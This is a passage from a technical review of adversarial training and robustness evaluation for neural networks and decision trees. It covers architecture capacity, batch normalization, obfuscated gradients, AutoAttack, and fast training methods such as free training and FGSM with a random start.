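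The same paper also reports experiments on neural networks. In ordinary training, a step is certain to lower the loss if the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, stays below $2/\eta$. With full-batch gradient descent on CIFAR10, sharpness usually rises to about that level and stays near it. Under adversarial training it also rises at first, but then oscillates with a downward trend and ends far below $2/\eta$. Feng and Paudice saw this on four architectures, including a residual network and a vision transformer, using squared error as the loss. Small random perturbations of the training images didn't have the same effect.

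These networks are much closer to the ones used in practice, but the sharpness measurement holds the adversarial examples fixed, because differentiating through the attack would take too much computation. Low sharpness therefore describes the loss used for each update. It is limited evidence that training is stable, because the robust loss can still bend sharply wherever the worst perturbation changes. In the $|\theta|$ example, the loss with δ fixed is a straight line with no curvature, while the robust loss has a sharp bend at zero.

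## From 2017: what the objective requires of a network and what it leaves open

Feng and Paudice used the same adversarial training procedure on four architectures, and for this reason people often call the method architecture-agnostic. This is true of the procedure, but the loss it can reach depends on the architecture. The procedure also relies on some properties that image classifiers usually have and other models may lack.

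### The exact sense of "architecture-agnostic"

The training loop uses only a network's loss and the gradients of that loss with respect to the input and the weights. The other steps are arithmetic on images and weights, such as taking signs, adding and clipping. No step depends on the network's specific layers, widths or activation functions, so a programmer can swap in any network with the same input and output format without changing the training code.

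Some methods of training robust networks lack this property. Methods that prove an upper bound on the loss usually track a set of possible values through the network layer by layer, using a separate rule for each type of layer. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) note in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that some provable methods apply only to a specific type of network.

Ordinary SGD is agnostic in the same sense, and nobody concludes from this that all architectures classify equally well. In the min-max objective, θ ranges over the weights of one fixed architecture. If $\Theta_A$ is the set of all weight settings for architecture $A$, the best attainable robust loss is

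$$V(A) = \inf_{\theta\in\Theta_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L_A(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The infimum, written inf, is the lowest value the loss can reach or approach. Cross-entropy often approaches its infimum without reaching it, because larger weights can always make a correct prediction slightly more confident.

Training searches $\Theta_A$ for good weights, and changing the architecture replaces $\Theta_A$ with a different set. Mądry and colleagues write that, for a fixed set of perturbations, the value of the problem is "entirely dependent on the architecture". They also take the data and the loss function as fixed. For a given architecture, $V$ never falls as ε grows.

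### Three points and their squares

Mądry and colleagues illustrate the role of architecture with a drawing of points that a straight line can separate, surrounded by squares that no straight line can separate. Three points are enough to show this, with positive examples at (0, 0) and (4, 4) and a negative example at (3, 1). If the attacker can move each point by up to ε = 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, the positions it can reach form a square around the original point with sides of length 2.

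The line $x_1 - x_2 = 1$ separates the three points, but no line separates the squares. The point (2, 2) is a corner of the negative example's square and lies halfway between the two positive examples. A linear score at a midpoint is the average of the scores at the two ends, so a linear classifier that gets both positive examples right also labels (2, 2) positive, and the attacker can move the negative example there. Every linear classifier therefore misclassifies at least one of the three examples under attack. A classifier that always answers "positive" misclassifies only one, so the lowest robust error a linear classifier can achieve is 1/3.

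Cross-entropy leads to the same classifier. Let $u$ be the score at (2, 2), with scores above zero meaning "negative". The worst-case loss on the negative example is at least $\log(1+e^{-u})$. Since the loss is convex in the score, the average loss on the two positive examples is at least $\log(1+e^{u})$. The robust loss is therefore at least

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\log(1+e^{-u}) + \tfrac{2}{3}\log(1+e^{u})$$

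This expression has a minimum of 0.637, where the positive class gets a probability of 2/3. The best robust linear classifier reaches this minimum with both input weights at zero, so it gives every input the same probabilities.

Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result, that setting all the weights of a linear classifier to zero is optimal once ε is large enough. For these three points, the threshold is ε = 0.5. Below the threshold, a line can separate the squares and $V$ is 0. At or above it, $V$ is 0.637.

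Adding one ReLU unit to the linear classifier removes the difficulty. Let the score be

$$s(x) = x_1 - 1.5 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 4)$$

and predict the negative class when $s$ is above zero. If $x_1 + x_2$ is at most 4, the score is $x_1 - 1.5$, and otherwise it is $2.5 - x_2$. In both cases it is the smaller of these two numbers. The classifier therefore answers "negative" exactly when $x_1$ is above 1.5 and $x_2$ is below 2.5.

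In the negative example's square, $x_1$ is at least 2 and $x_2$ is at most 2, so the score is at least 0.5. In the square around (0, 0), $x_1$ is at most 1, and in the square around (4, 4), $x_2$ is at least 3, so the score is at most −0.5 in both. Every point in the three squares is therefore classified correctly. Multiplying the score by 10 reduces the worst-case loss to 0.0067, and larger multiples bring it arbitrarily close to zero, so $V$ is 0 for this architecture.

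The table compares this classifier with three linear ones.

| Rule for answering "negative" | Errors without attack | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 - x_2 > 1$ | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| $x_1 - 0.8x_2 > 2$ | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Never | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| $s(x) > 0$, with one ReLU unit | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

No line with perfect clean accuracy can do better under attack than the classifier in the second row. The negative example at (3, 1) is halfway between (1, −1) and (5, 3), which are corners of the two positive squares. A line that classifies the negative example correctly must therefore misclassify at least one of those corners, and the attacker can also defeat it at (2, 2). Linear classifiers face a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy on these points, but the classifier with a ReLU unit doesn't.

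Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructs classification tasks where every classifier in a simple class has a high loss under ℓ∞ attack but more complex classifiers are robust. In some of these tasks, the robust classifiers must be exponentially more complex. Nakkiran suggests that the trade-off seen in practice may come from the structure of current classifiers rather than the task. The constructions prove that this is possible, but they aren't evidence that photographs behave the same way.

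### When one architecture contains another

Suppose architecture $B$ can represent every function that architecture $A$ can. Then

$$V(B) \le V(A)$$

For any weights of $A$, some weights of $B$ give the same function, so $B$ can reach any robust loss that $A$ can. In the example, the network with the ReLU unit can represent any linear classifier by setting that unit's coefficient to zero, and adding the unit lowers $V$ from 0.637 to 0.

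Widening a network usually produces this kind of nesting, because the wider network can set the outgoing weights of the extra units to zero. The inequality holds for any data, norm and ε, but it guarantees only that $V$ doesn't rise. For the three points, for example, $V$ is already 0, so a second ReLU unit can't lower it.

Many pairs of architectures aren't nested, so the argument doesn't rank them. The number of weights doesn't determine the ranking either, so comparing them takes experiments. Liu and colleagues trained ResNet18, a residual network, and VGG, a network without shortcuts, on CIFAR10. ResNet18 had fewer weights, but its error was slightly lower under a strong 100-step attack (57.3% compared with 58.2%) and far lower on clean images (18.6% compared with 28.3%). These errors come from trained networks, so they are only indirect evidence about $V$.

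A low $V$ also doesn't guarantee that training will find the weights that achieve it. In the three-point example, we chose the weights by hand instead of training them. In a deep network, SGD may settle on much worse weights than the best available.

The inequality also doesn't cover test error. It compares the best weights of two architectures, while training finds weights that fit a sample. A larger architecture can lower the robust loss on the training images and still do worse on new ones. The wide CIFAR10 network from 2017 had enough capacity to fit its training images against PGD, so lack of capacity alone can't explain why it failed on test images.

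Data may explain more of them. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows that in a simple model of data, robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning. The gap doesn't depend on the training algorithm or the type of model, so no choice of architecture would remove it in that setting. The paper reports a similar gap in experiments on image data sets. This explanation is compatible with Nakkiran's, since a task could need both a richer classifier and more examples.

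### The capacity experiments of 2017

Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of network size. Their smallest MNIST network had two convolutional layers with 2 and 4 filters and a fully connected layer of 64 units. They then repeatedly doubled the number of filters and units. Four doublings give the size of their main MNIST network.

Even the small networks learned to classify digits accurately with ordinary training, but with PGD training at ε = 0.3 they predicted the same class for every image. As capacity increased, PGD training began to work and the loss on adversarial training examples fell.

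On CIFAR10, they compared a standard residual network, which they called simple, with a version whose layers were ten times wider. The table shows how both networks, after PGD training, performed under white-box attack at ε = 8.

| Attack | Simple | Wide | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 87.3% | 7.9 points |
| FGSM | 51.7% | 56.1% | 4.4 points |
| PGD, 7 steps | 47.1% | 50.0% | 2.9 points |
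| PGD, 20 steps | 43.7% | 45.8% | 2.1 points |

The gain from width is much larger on clean images than under the strongest attack. Making adjacent layers ten times wider multiplies the weights between them by about 100, but this raised robust accuracy by only two points. Under 20-step PGD, the simple network kept 55% of the images it got right without an attack, while the wide one kept 52%.

Clean accuracy is better evidence for the role of capacity. With ordinary training, the simple network reached 92.7% and the wide one 95.2%. PGD training lowered these figures by 13.3 and 7.9 points, respectively. The wide network also resisted transfer attacks better. When the attacker ran PGD on an independently trained copy of the same size, the simple network was right 57.7% of the time and the wide one 64.2%.

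A two-point difference is also small compared with the effect of training settings. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) surveyed the settings that different papers used for CIFAR10 and listed the weight decay of Mądry and colleagues as 0.0002. When they raised it from that value to 0.0005 in their own experiments on a wide residual network, accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 52.1% to 56.6%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. The architecture was the same, so $V$ was too. Comparing two architectures under one set of training settings can therefore rank them differently than comparing each under its own best settings.

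Widening the network did not make up for training with a weak attack. After training on FGSM examples, both the simple and the wide network misclassified every test image under PGD.

### Two explanations for the collapse

Mądry and colleagues attribute the collapse on MNIST to limited capacity. In their view, a small network has to give up accuracy on clean digits to gain any robustness. The same happens to linear classifiers in the three-point example, where the weights that minimize the robust loss produce the same answer for every input.

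The same outcome could come from a failure of training. Liu and colleagues describe how this can happen in networks with ReLU units. A unit is dead if its input is negative for every training image, because its output is then always zero. Adversarial training tends to produce more dead units because small perturbations don't change their output, which makes them useful against an attacker. If all the units in one layer die, the later layers get no information about the image and can only give a constant output. The gradient can't pass back through the dead layer, so the earlier layers stop changing and training can't recover. Liu and colleagues report that this usually happens when the network is narrow and ε is large, which fits the MNIST experiments.

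They also found that large values of ε slow the start of training. Over the first 2,000 updates on CIFAR10, networks trained with a larger ε had smaller gradients and stayed closer to their initial weights, and their robust training error fell more slowly.

According to Liu and colleagues, small architectures often have good robust weights that training at a constant ε fails to find. As evidence, they cite work that obtained small robust networks by pruning large ones (removing weights after training). This doesn't prove that the small MNIST networks of 2017 had such weights, because a pruned network may keep its wide layers and lose only some connections, which makes its architecture different from that of a narrow network.

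The main MNIST network ended up using only three of its first-layer filters. Doubling the smallest network once already gives it four, enough to form a similar first layer. Beyond the smallest size, the first layer was therefore probably wide enough, though the later layers may still have been too narrow.

Liu and colleagues tried to keep training from getting stuck by starting with a small ε and raising it gradually. The architecture and the final ε stayed the same, so any improvement had to come from better training, not a lower $V$. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, raising ε along a cosine curve reduced the error under a gradient-free attack from 19.6% to 16.8%. For ResNet18 on CIFAR10, a linear increase reduced the error under the 100-step attack from 57.3% to 55.7%.

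Pang and colleagues found almost no benefit from a similar warm-up on ResNet-18. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.5% without it and between 48.2% and 48.5% with it. The two groups' results may differ partly because they chose the final network differently. Liu and colleagues tested the network at the end of 200 epochs, while Pang and colleagues tested the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD. Warm-up seems most useful when training would otherwise stall, as it can in small networks or at large ε.

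### Input gradients and decision trees

The loop can run only if the model has an input gradient, and the attack works only if following that gradient raises the loss. A decision tree classifies an input with a series of tests, such as whether a feature is above 0.5. Its output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so the input gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD can't move from its starting point.

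The min-max objective still makes sense for trees, because a tree has a worst-case loss within each ε-ball, but it needs a different inner solver. Chen, Zhang and colleagues built one into the usual algorithm for growing a tree in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019).

That algorithm adds one split at a time. At each node it tries every feature $j$ and threshold η (here not a learning rate), and keeps the pair with the highest score, for instance the one that best separates the classes. Chen and colleagues replace the score $S$ with the lowest score that an attacker can cause by moving the training examples within their ε-balls:

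$$\max_{j,\,\eta}\;\; \min_{x_i' \in B_\varepsilon(x_i)} S(j, \eta)$$

A higher score is better here, so the maximum and minimum have changed places. In their example with ten points, one split has an accuracy of 80% on the original points, but an attacker can reduce this to zero. A split on another feature has an accuracy of 70% under every allowed perturbation, so it has the higher robust score.

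For a given split, the attacker can affect only the examples whose feature $j$ is within ε of the threshold, and can push each one left or right. With 20 such examples there are about a million combinations. Finding the worst combination is NP-hard in general, and the algorithm would have to do it for every feature and threshold at every node.

For boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, Chen and colleagues check only four cases: the attacker leaves all the examples in place, pushes them all left, pushes them all right, or makes them all switch sides. The lowest of the four scores can't be below the true minimum, so this search, like PGD, can underestimate the attacker but never overestimate it. The method also picks each split greedily, so it doesn't directly minimize the robust loss of the finished tree.

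On MNIST, 200 boosted trees had 98.0% accuracy with either ordinary or robust training. Robust training raised the average ℓ∞ change that a gradient-free attack needed to fool them from 0.072 to 0.373. For small models with two classes, an exact method can find the smallest change that fools them. For telling 2s from 6s, this change averaged 0.064 for ordinary trees and 0.315 for robust ones. The gradient-free attack gave 0.168 and 0.406, so it greatly overstated the robustness of the ordinary trees.

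On some other data sets, the gains were smaller and accuracy fell more. On HIGGS, which has 10.5 million training examples with 28 features, the average change needed rose from 0.014 to 0.022, while accuracy fell from 76.0% to 70.9%. Some data sets also required deeper trees to keep accuracy close to that of ordinary training, which resembles the need for capacity in neural networks.

Later work improved the inner solver. According to *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021), the GROOT method efficiently computes the worst-case value of one common splitting score. The TREANT method handles any convex score but takes longer because it runs an iterative solver for each split.

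Work on boosted trees suggests that the outer step also requires a model whose earlier parts can be revised during training. In 2016, Kantchelian and colleagues added adversarial examples to the training data in each round of boosting, but robustness to ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations didn't improve. Chen and colleagues suggest that the earliest trees caused the problem, because boosting never revises them and they remain easy to attack. In a neural network, each SGD step can adjust all the weights in response to new adversarial examples.

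Even a differentiable network can have input gradients that are useless to an attacker. These are called obfuscated gradients, and they make the network look more robust than it is.

### A separate loss for each image

The objective takes a maximum for each image separately, which assumes that the loss on one image doesn't depend on the others. Batch normalization breaks this assumption. For each channel, it subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ, then applies a learned scale and shift:

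$$\hat h_i = \frac{h_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

In train mode, μ and σ come from the current batch. In evaluation mode, they are fixed numbers, usually running averages recorded during training.

Suppose three images in a batch have channel values 0, 1 and 2. Their mean is 1 and their standard deviation is 0.82, so the second image's normalized value is 0. If the attacker changes the third image so that its value rises to 5, the mean becomes 2 and the standard deviation becomes 2.16. The second image's normalized value is now −0.46, although the image itself has not changed. In train mode the attacker is therefore solving one joint problem for the whole batch, and the gradient for each image includes its effect on the losses of the others.

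In evaluation mode, each image's loss again doesn't depend on the other images in the batch. But the weight update normally still uses train mode, so the attack and the update use slightly different functions. The mathematical description of the loop doesn't specify a mode, so anyone who implements it on a network with batch normalization has to choose one.

Pang and colleagues report that Mądry and colleagues used train mode during the attack, while the code for TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training, used evaluation mode. Pang and colleagues compared the two modes on six architectures. Evaluation mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.34 points in either direction. They recommend evaluation mode because a multi-step attack in train mode also records statistics from its intermediate images, which then enter the running averages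 that the network uses at test time.

A larger effect appears when a batch mixes clean and adversarial images. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained ResNet-152 on ImageNet with a 30-step attack at ε = 16. They tested it against a 2,000-step attack targeting a random wrong class.

| Training data and normalization | Accuracy under the 2,000-step attack |
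|---|---|
| Clean and adversarial images, shared batch normalization | 20.9% |
| Adversarial images only, batch normalization | 39.2% |
| Clean and adversarial images, separate batch normalization | 38.3% |
| Clean and adversarial images, group normalization | 39.0% |

Removing the clean images almost doubled robust accuracy. Keeping them worked nearly as well when clean and adversarial images were normalized separately, or when the network used group normalization, which computes its statistics from each image alone. These two results suggest that the shared normalization statistics caused the problem, rather than the clean images themselves.

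Xie and Yuille argue that clean and adversarial images come from different distributions, so a single mean and variance fits neither well. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) also finds clearly different means and variances for the two kinds of image. But separate normalization has a drawback, because nobody knows at test time which images an attacker has altered. The 38.3% in the table applies when the network uses the adversarial statistics throughout.

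Xie and Yuille found that mixed training could still give robust networks on ImageNet at ε = 8, and they cite similar results on MNIST and CIFAR10. They suggest that the two distributions are closer together in these cases.

Their results may also help explain why multi-step training failed in 2016. Kurakin and colleagues recommended batch normalization for ImageNet and trained on mixed batches, the combination that did worst in the table. But the mixed network of Xie and Yuille still resisted the attack on 20.9% of images, so the mixture is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

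Even without clean images, switching between modes lowered robust accuracy. At the end of training, the variances in individual batches still differed from the running averages on some channels. Using the running averages for the last ten epochs of training raised robust accuracy by another 3.0 points.

### Random layers

PGD also relies on the same weights and image always giving the same loss. Dropout breaks this assumption during training by switching off random units. In some networks, layers that add noise or transform the image at random also break it, and these may stay active at test time.

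Write ω for the random choice, so that the loss becomes $L(\theta, x+\delta, y; \omega)$. The original formula then has two possible versions:

$$\max_{\delta}\, \mathbb{E}_\omega[L] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\max_{\delta} L\big]$$

On the left, the attacker has to choose a perturbation before the random draw, while on the right the attacker sees the draw first. The difference between the two sides can be large. Suppose the loss is δ or −δ with equal probability, and δ can be anything from −1 to 1. An attacker who doesn't know the draw can't raise the average loss above 0, but one who does can always get a loss of 1.

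A trainer can implement the right-hand version by fixing the random draw for each batch and using it for both the attack and the weight update. If the layer stays random at test time, this trains the network against an attacker who knows more than a real one would. The left-hand version requires the gradient of the average loss, which the attack can only estimate from samples.

The sign step makes a noisy gradient estimate especially harmful. Suppose the true average gradient for a pixel is 0.1, and each draw adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. A single draw gives 1.1 or −0.9, so its sign is right only half the time. Averaging 100 draws at each step gives the right sign about four times in five, but takes 100 times as many backpropagation passes. An attack that uses one new draw per step may fail because its steps are nearly random, even if the network isn't robust.

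Dropout is simpler to handle. Since it is normally off at test time, the trainer can switch it off during the attack and leave it on for the weight update. The attack then targets the network that will be used at test time, but the update adjusts a randomly thinned version of it. As with batch normalization, training still runs, but the attack, which raises the loss, and the update, which lowers it, no longer act on exactly the same function.

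### Inputs without a natural distance

The ε-ball is useful only if all the inputs inside it should have the same label. The usual norms match human perception only loosely, but an image's colour values all use the same scale, so a single ε has a similar meaning for each.

Because the columns of a data table can have different units, Chen and colleagues rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1. They note that each feature could instead have its own ε. With rescaling, ε = 0.2 allows a feature to change by up to a fifth of its range, which is 12 years for ages from 20 to 80. It would also allow a yes-or-no feature coded as 0 or 1 to take the value 0.2, which no real input can have.

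Chen and colleagues used ε = 0.2 on a diabetes data set with eight features. Robust training of a single tree raised the average smallest change that made it misclassify a patient from 0.060 to 0.203, while accuracy fell from 74.7% to 68.8%. Whether the added robustness is worth the lost accuracy is a medical question, because it depends on whether patients whose measurements differ by a fifth of the range should get the same diagnosis. GROOT lets users set separate limits for the features, and TREANT lets them describe the attacker's abilities with rules.

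Text has no small steps between one word and the next, so gradient attacks on language models often perturb the models' internal vectors instead.

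## From 2018: how well projected gradient descent solves the inner problem

An attacker can get gradients of little use even from a network with ordinary layers and a sensible ε-ball. The resulting weak attack gives the network the wrong examples to learn from during training, and during testing it makes the network look more robust than it is. From 2018, researchers documented both problems and tried to find out how few steps the training attack could use and still work.

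### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers accepted at one machine-learning conference, ICLR 2018. The papers claimed white-box robustness without proofs. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper distinguishes three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence includes an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding, or because the computation is numerically unstable.
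- Stochastic gradients come from random layers or random changes to the input, so one gradient is a poor estimate of the average.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when the defence passes the image through a long repeated computation, which behaves like an extremely deep network.

Athalye and colleagues found a way around each kind. They handle shattered gradients by leaving the forward pass unchanged and replacing the operation that causes the problem with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one decimal place. The true input gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD can't move. But rounding changes each value only slightly, so the attacker can treat it as having no effect in the backward pass. If a pixel value of 0.42 is rounded to 0.4 and the loss has a slope of 3 at 0.4, the attacker uses 3 as the gradient and raises the pixel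 value. Once it passes 0.45, the classifier receives 0.5 instead of 0.4.

The attacks handle stochastic gradients by averaging the gradient over many random draws. When gradients vanish or explode because of a repeated computation, the attacks search only among inputs which that computation leaves unchanged, so they don't need to differentiate through it.

These attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly, within the original papers' perturbation budgets. Accuracy fell to 0% for four defences, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the other three. Some designers had combined their defence with adversarial training, but these figures are for the defence alone.

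The two defences without obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. PGD training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR10 at ε = 0.031, close to what Mądry and colleagues had reported. Cascade adversarial training, which uses one-step examples and stored examples from an earlier network, kept 15% accuracy at about half that ε. Attacks on the PGD-trained network often succeeded, which Athalye and colleagues took as a sign that its gradients were useful.

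They also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than a multi-step attack.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- Random sampling in the ε-ball finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- An attack without any limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Raising ε doesn't raise the attack's success rate.

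Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network successfully against ℓ∞ attacks, but it showed the black-box sign under ℓ2 attacks, so the checks are worth repeating for each norm. A network that passes them may still not be robust.

### AutoAttack

Testing a network with PGD requires choosing a step size, a number of steps and a loss, and a poor choice makes the network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two reasons PGD fails. They also found that the loss stops rising after a few steps of PGD, so using many steps doesn't mean the attack is strong.

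Their replacement, Auto-PGD, adjusts its own step size:

1. Begin with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the ℓ∞ ball.
2. Take ordinary projected steps, but combine each one with part of the previous movement, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25.
3. At fixed checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Halve it too if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss hasn't improved since.
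4. After halving, continue from the best point found so far.

With 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack therefore begins with a long search of the whole ball and ends with small local improvements. The user chooses only the number of steps.

Cross-entropy depends on the scale of the scores, which can leave PGD without a gradient to follow. If the scores are (3, 1, 0) and the first class is correct, that class has a probability of 0.84, and the gradient is large enough to follow. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no prediction, but it reduces the probabilities of the wrong classes to at most about $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. The input gradient is then exactly zero, and PGD can't start.

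Croce and Hein found this on a published CIFAR10 defence. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD barely affected accuracy until they divided the scores by a constant. They proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that such rescaling can't change. With $z_{(1)}$ for the highest score and $z_{(3)}$ for the third highest, it is

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

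For the scores above it is −2/3, before and after multiplying by 100. It becomes positive only when the classifier is wrong.

Rescaling can also mislead attacks on text, including those that use only the output probabilities. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* tests a film-review classifier deliberately made overconfident by rescaling its scores. Its clean accuracy stayed at 88.96%, but its accuracy under a word-substitution attack rose from 20.42% to 59.29%. The rescaling changes no predictions, so it can't have changed the true robustness. A model trained with Danskin's Descent Direction, adapted to text, reached 61.07% under the same attack. The paper traces this model's overconfidence to a step that normalizes the gradients, and most of the apparent gains in robustness disappeared after recalibration. This undermines the method's results on text, though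 not necessarily those on images.

AutoAttack combines four attacks that fail in different circumstances:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD on a targeted version of the DLR loss, run once for each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, also run for nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and queries the network up to 5,000 times.

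Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. They measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in almost every case, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks.

They also compared attacks and losses on the 43 networks in this collection that used ℓ∞ training and had no random layers. The table shows the networks' average accuracy under each combination of attack and loss, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. The fixed-step version is the one that most often did best among those they tried.

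| Attack | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, fixed step | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss strengthened the attack by more than four points on average, while improving the step rule added 0.8 to 1.9 points. The conjecture that PGD is about as good as any first-order attack was therefore closer to correct for PGD's search method than for the loss it maximizes.

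The averages include networks with obfuscated gradients, on which PGD does especially badly. For the original PGD training method, RobustBench accuracy under AutoAttack is less than two points below the 2017 figure for 20-step PGD. PGD seems to be a fairly good attack on networks trained against it, but a much less reliable test of other defences.

### Free training

A seven-step attack makes each weight update several times as expensive, and most of that computation produces input gradients that training uses once and discards. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, reduced this waste by taking both the weight gradients and the input gradient from each backward pass. Free training works as follows:

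1. Take a batch of images and add the perturbations δ left over from the previous batch.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass on $x+\delta$ to get both gradients.
3. Move δ by α in the direction of the input gradient's sign, and clip it to the ε-ball.
4. Take an SGD step on the weights, using the weight gradient from the same pass.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the same batch $m$ times, then go on to the next batch.

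With $m = 8$, each batch requires eight passes, as many as in seven-step PGD training. But the method updates the weights eight times per batch instead of once, so it needs far fewer epochs. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast training, runs the method with eight replays for ten epochs, or 80 passes over the data.

The saving makes the attack less exact. The weights change after every attack step, so the attacker never finishes a search against any one network. The first pass on a new batch uses perturbations computed for different images, which can still help because some perturbations fool a network on many images. But the argument from Danskin's theorem requires a maximizer for the current weights, so it applies even less well here than to PGD training.

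Shafahi and colleagues report that this compromise gave robustness comparable to PGD training on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, with little more computation than ordinary training. They say it was 7 to 30 times faster than other strong methods. On ImageNet they trained a network with 40% accuracy under PGD attacks in two days on one workstation with four graphics processors. A year earlier, *Adversarial Logit Pairing* had used 53 machines for multi-step training on ImageNet.

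The loop is also easy to apply to different architectures. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) applied it to 36, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. They then attacked the trained networks with adversarial examples computed on other networks, at ε = 16 on ImageNet. The adversarially trained networks correctly classified 48.09% of the examples from ordinary networks, but only 13.16% of those from other adversarially trained networks. A black-box check for obfuscated gradients can therefore miss them if the attacker computes the examples on an ordinary network.

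*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, describes another way to save computation, called YOPO. Because the perturbation enters the network through its first layer, YOPO can compute the gradient with respect to that layer's output and reuse it for several attack steps. Each of those steps needs only the first layer, but the reused gradient becomes less accurate as the perturbation changes.

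In *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning*, Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019) update the weights and the perturbations together throughout training, without running a complete attack at any update. They prove that their method converges to a saddle point if the loss is convex in the weights and strictly concave in the perturbation. They acknowledge that neural networks don't meet these conditions, so the evidence for the method on real networks is experimental.

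An adversary that keeps its perturbations from one batch to the next might get stuck near a poor local maximum during training and no longer provide a useful test. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes this risk for an adversary that takes three steps per batch and tries to raise a reconstruction loss, not a classifier's error. For evaluation, the paper therefore uses a new adversary on every batch and gives it more steps. The same precaution makes sense for classifiers, whatever shortcut their training used.

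### One step from a random start

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) returned to one-step attacks, which had failed badly in 2016 and 2017. Their version starts at a random point $\eta$ in the ε-ball and takes one large step from there:

$$\delta = \Pi\big(\eta + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y))\big), \qquad \alpha = 1.25\,\varepsilon$$

The training loop needs two passes per batch, one for the attack and one for the weights. With a suitable learning-rate schedule, these two passes were enough to train networks about as robust as those from slower methods.

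The method can still fail through catastrophic overfitting. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) describes this in plain FGSM training, where the network seems to train successfully for a while and then suddenly can't resist PGD at all.

Robey, Latorre and colleagues give a clear example in a 2024 paper with the same title as Cevher's talk, *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 with FGSM. The best checkpoint (saved copy of the weights) had 42.64% accuracy under ten-step PGD, and the last had 1.49%. The last checkpoint was more accurate on FGSM examples (94.22%) than on clean images (75.43%), so FGSM had stopped working as an attack.

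### Local linearity and catastrophic overfitting

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) attribute the benefit of a random start to smaller perturbations, which stay closer to the region where the loss is nearly linear. They argue that producing more varied adversarial examples matters less.

With ε = 8 the step is 10. If a colour value's perturbation starts at −5 and moves up, it ends at 5. If it starts at 3, it reaches 13 and is clipped to 8. On average, 5 out of 8 values end at the edge of the box, and the perturbations of the others end between 2 and 8 in size. The Euclidean length of the whole perturbation is about 89% of that of the FGSM perturbation, which changes every value by the full 8. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that a random start always reduces the expected length.

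If this explanation is right, a shorter step should help even without randomness. They compared the random-start method with plain FGSM using a step of 7/255, and concluded that variety wasn't crucial. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) also finds no catastrophic overfitting with FGSM steps of 4/255. A shorter step is only a partial solution, because the attack can't reach part of the ball.

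The loss can curve more within a larger ball, so the random start should fail as ε grows. At ε = 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 22.24% accuracy after random-start training and 30.65% after ten-step PGD training, both under a 50-step attack with ten restarts.

Their remedy, GradAlign, penalizes curvature directly. It compares the input gradient at the image with the gradient at a random nearby point and adds a penalty proportional to

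$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)$$

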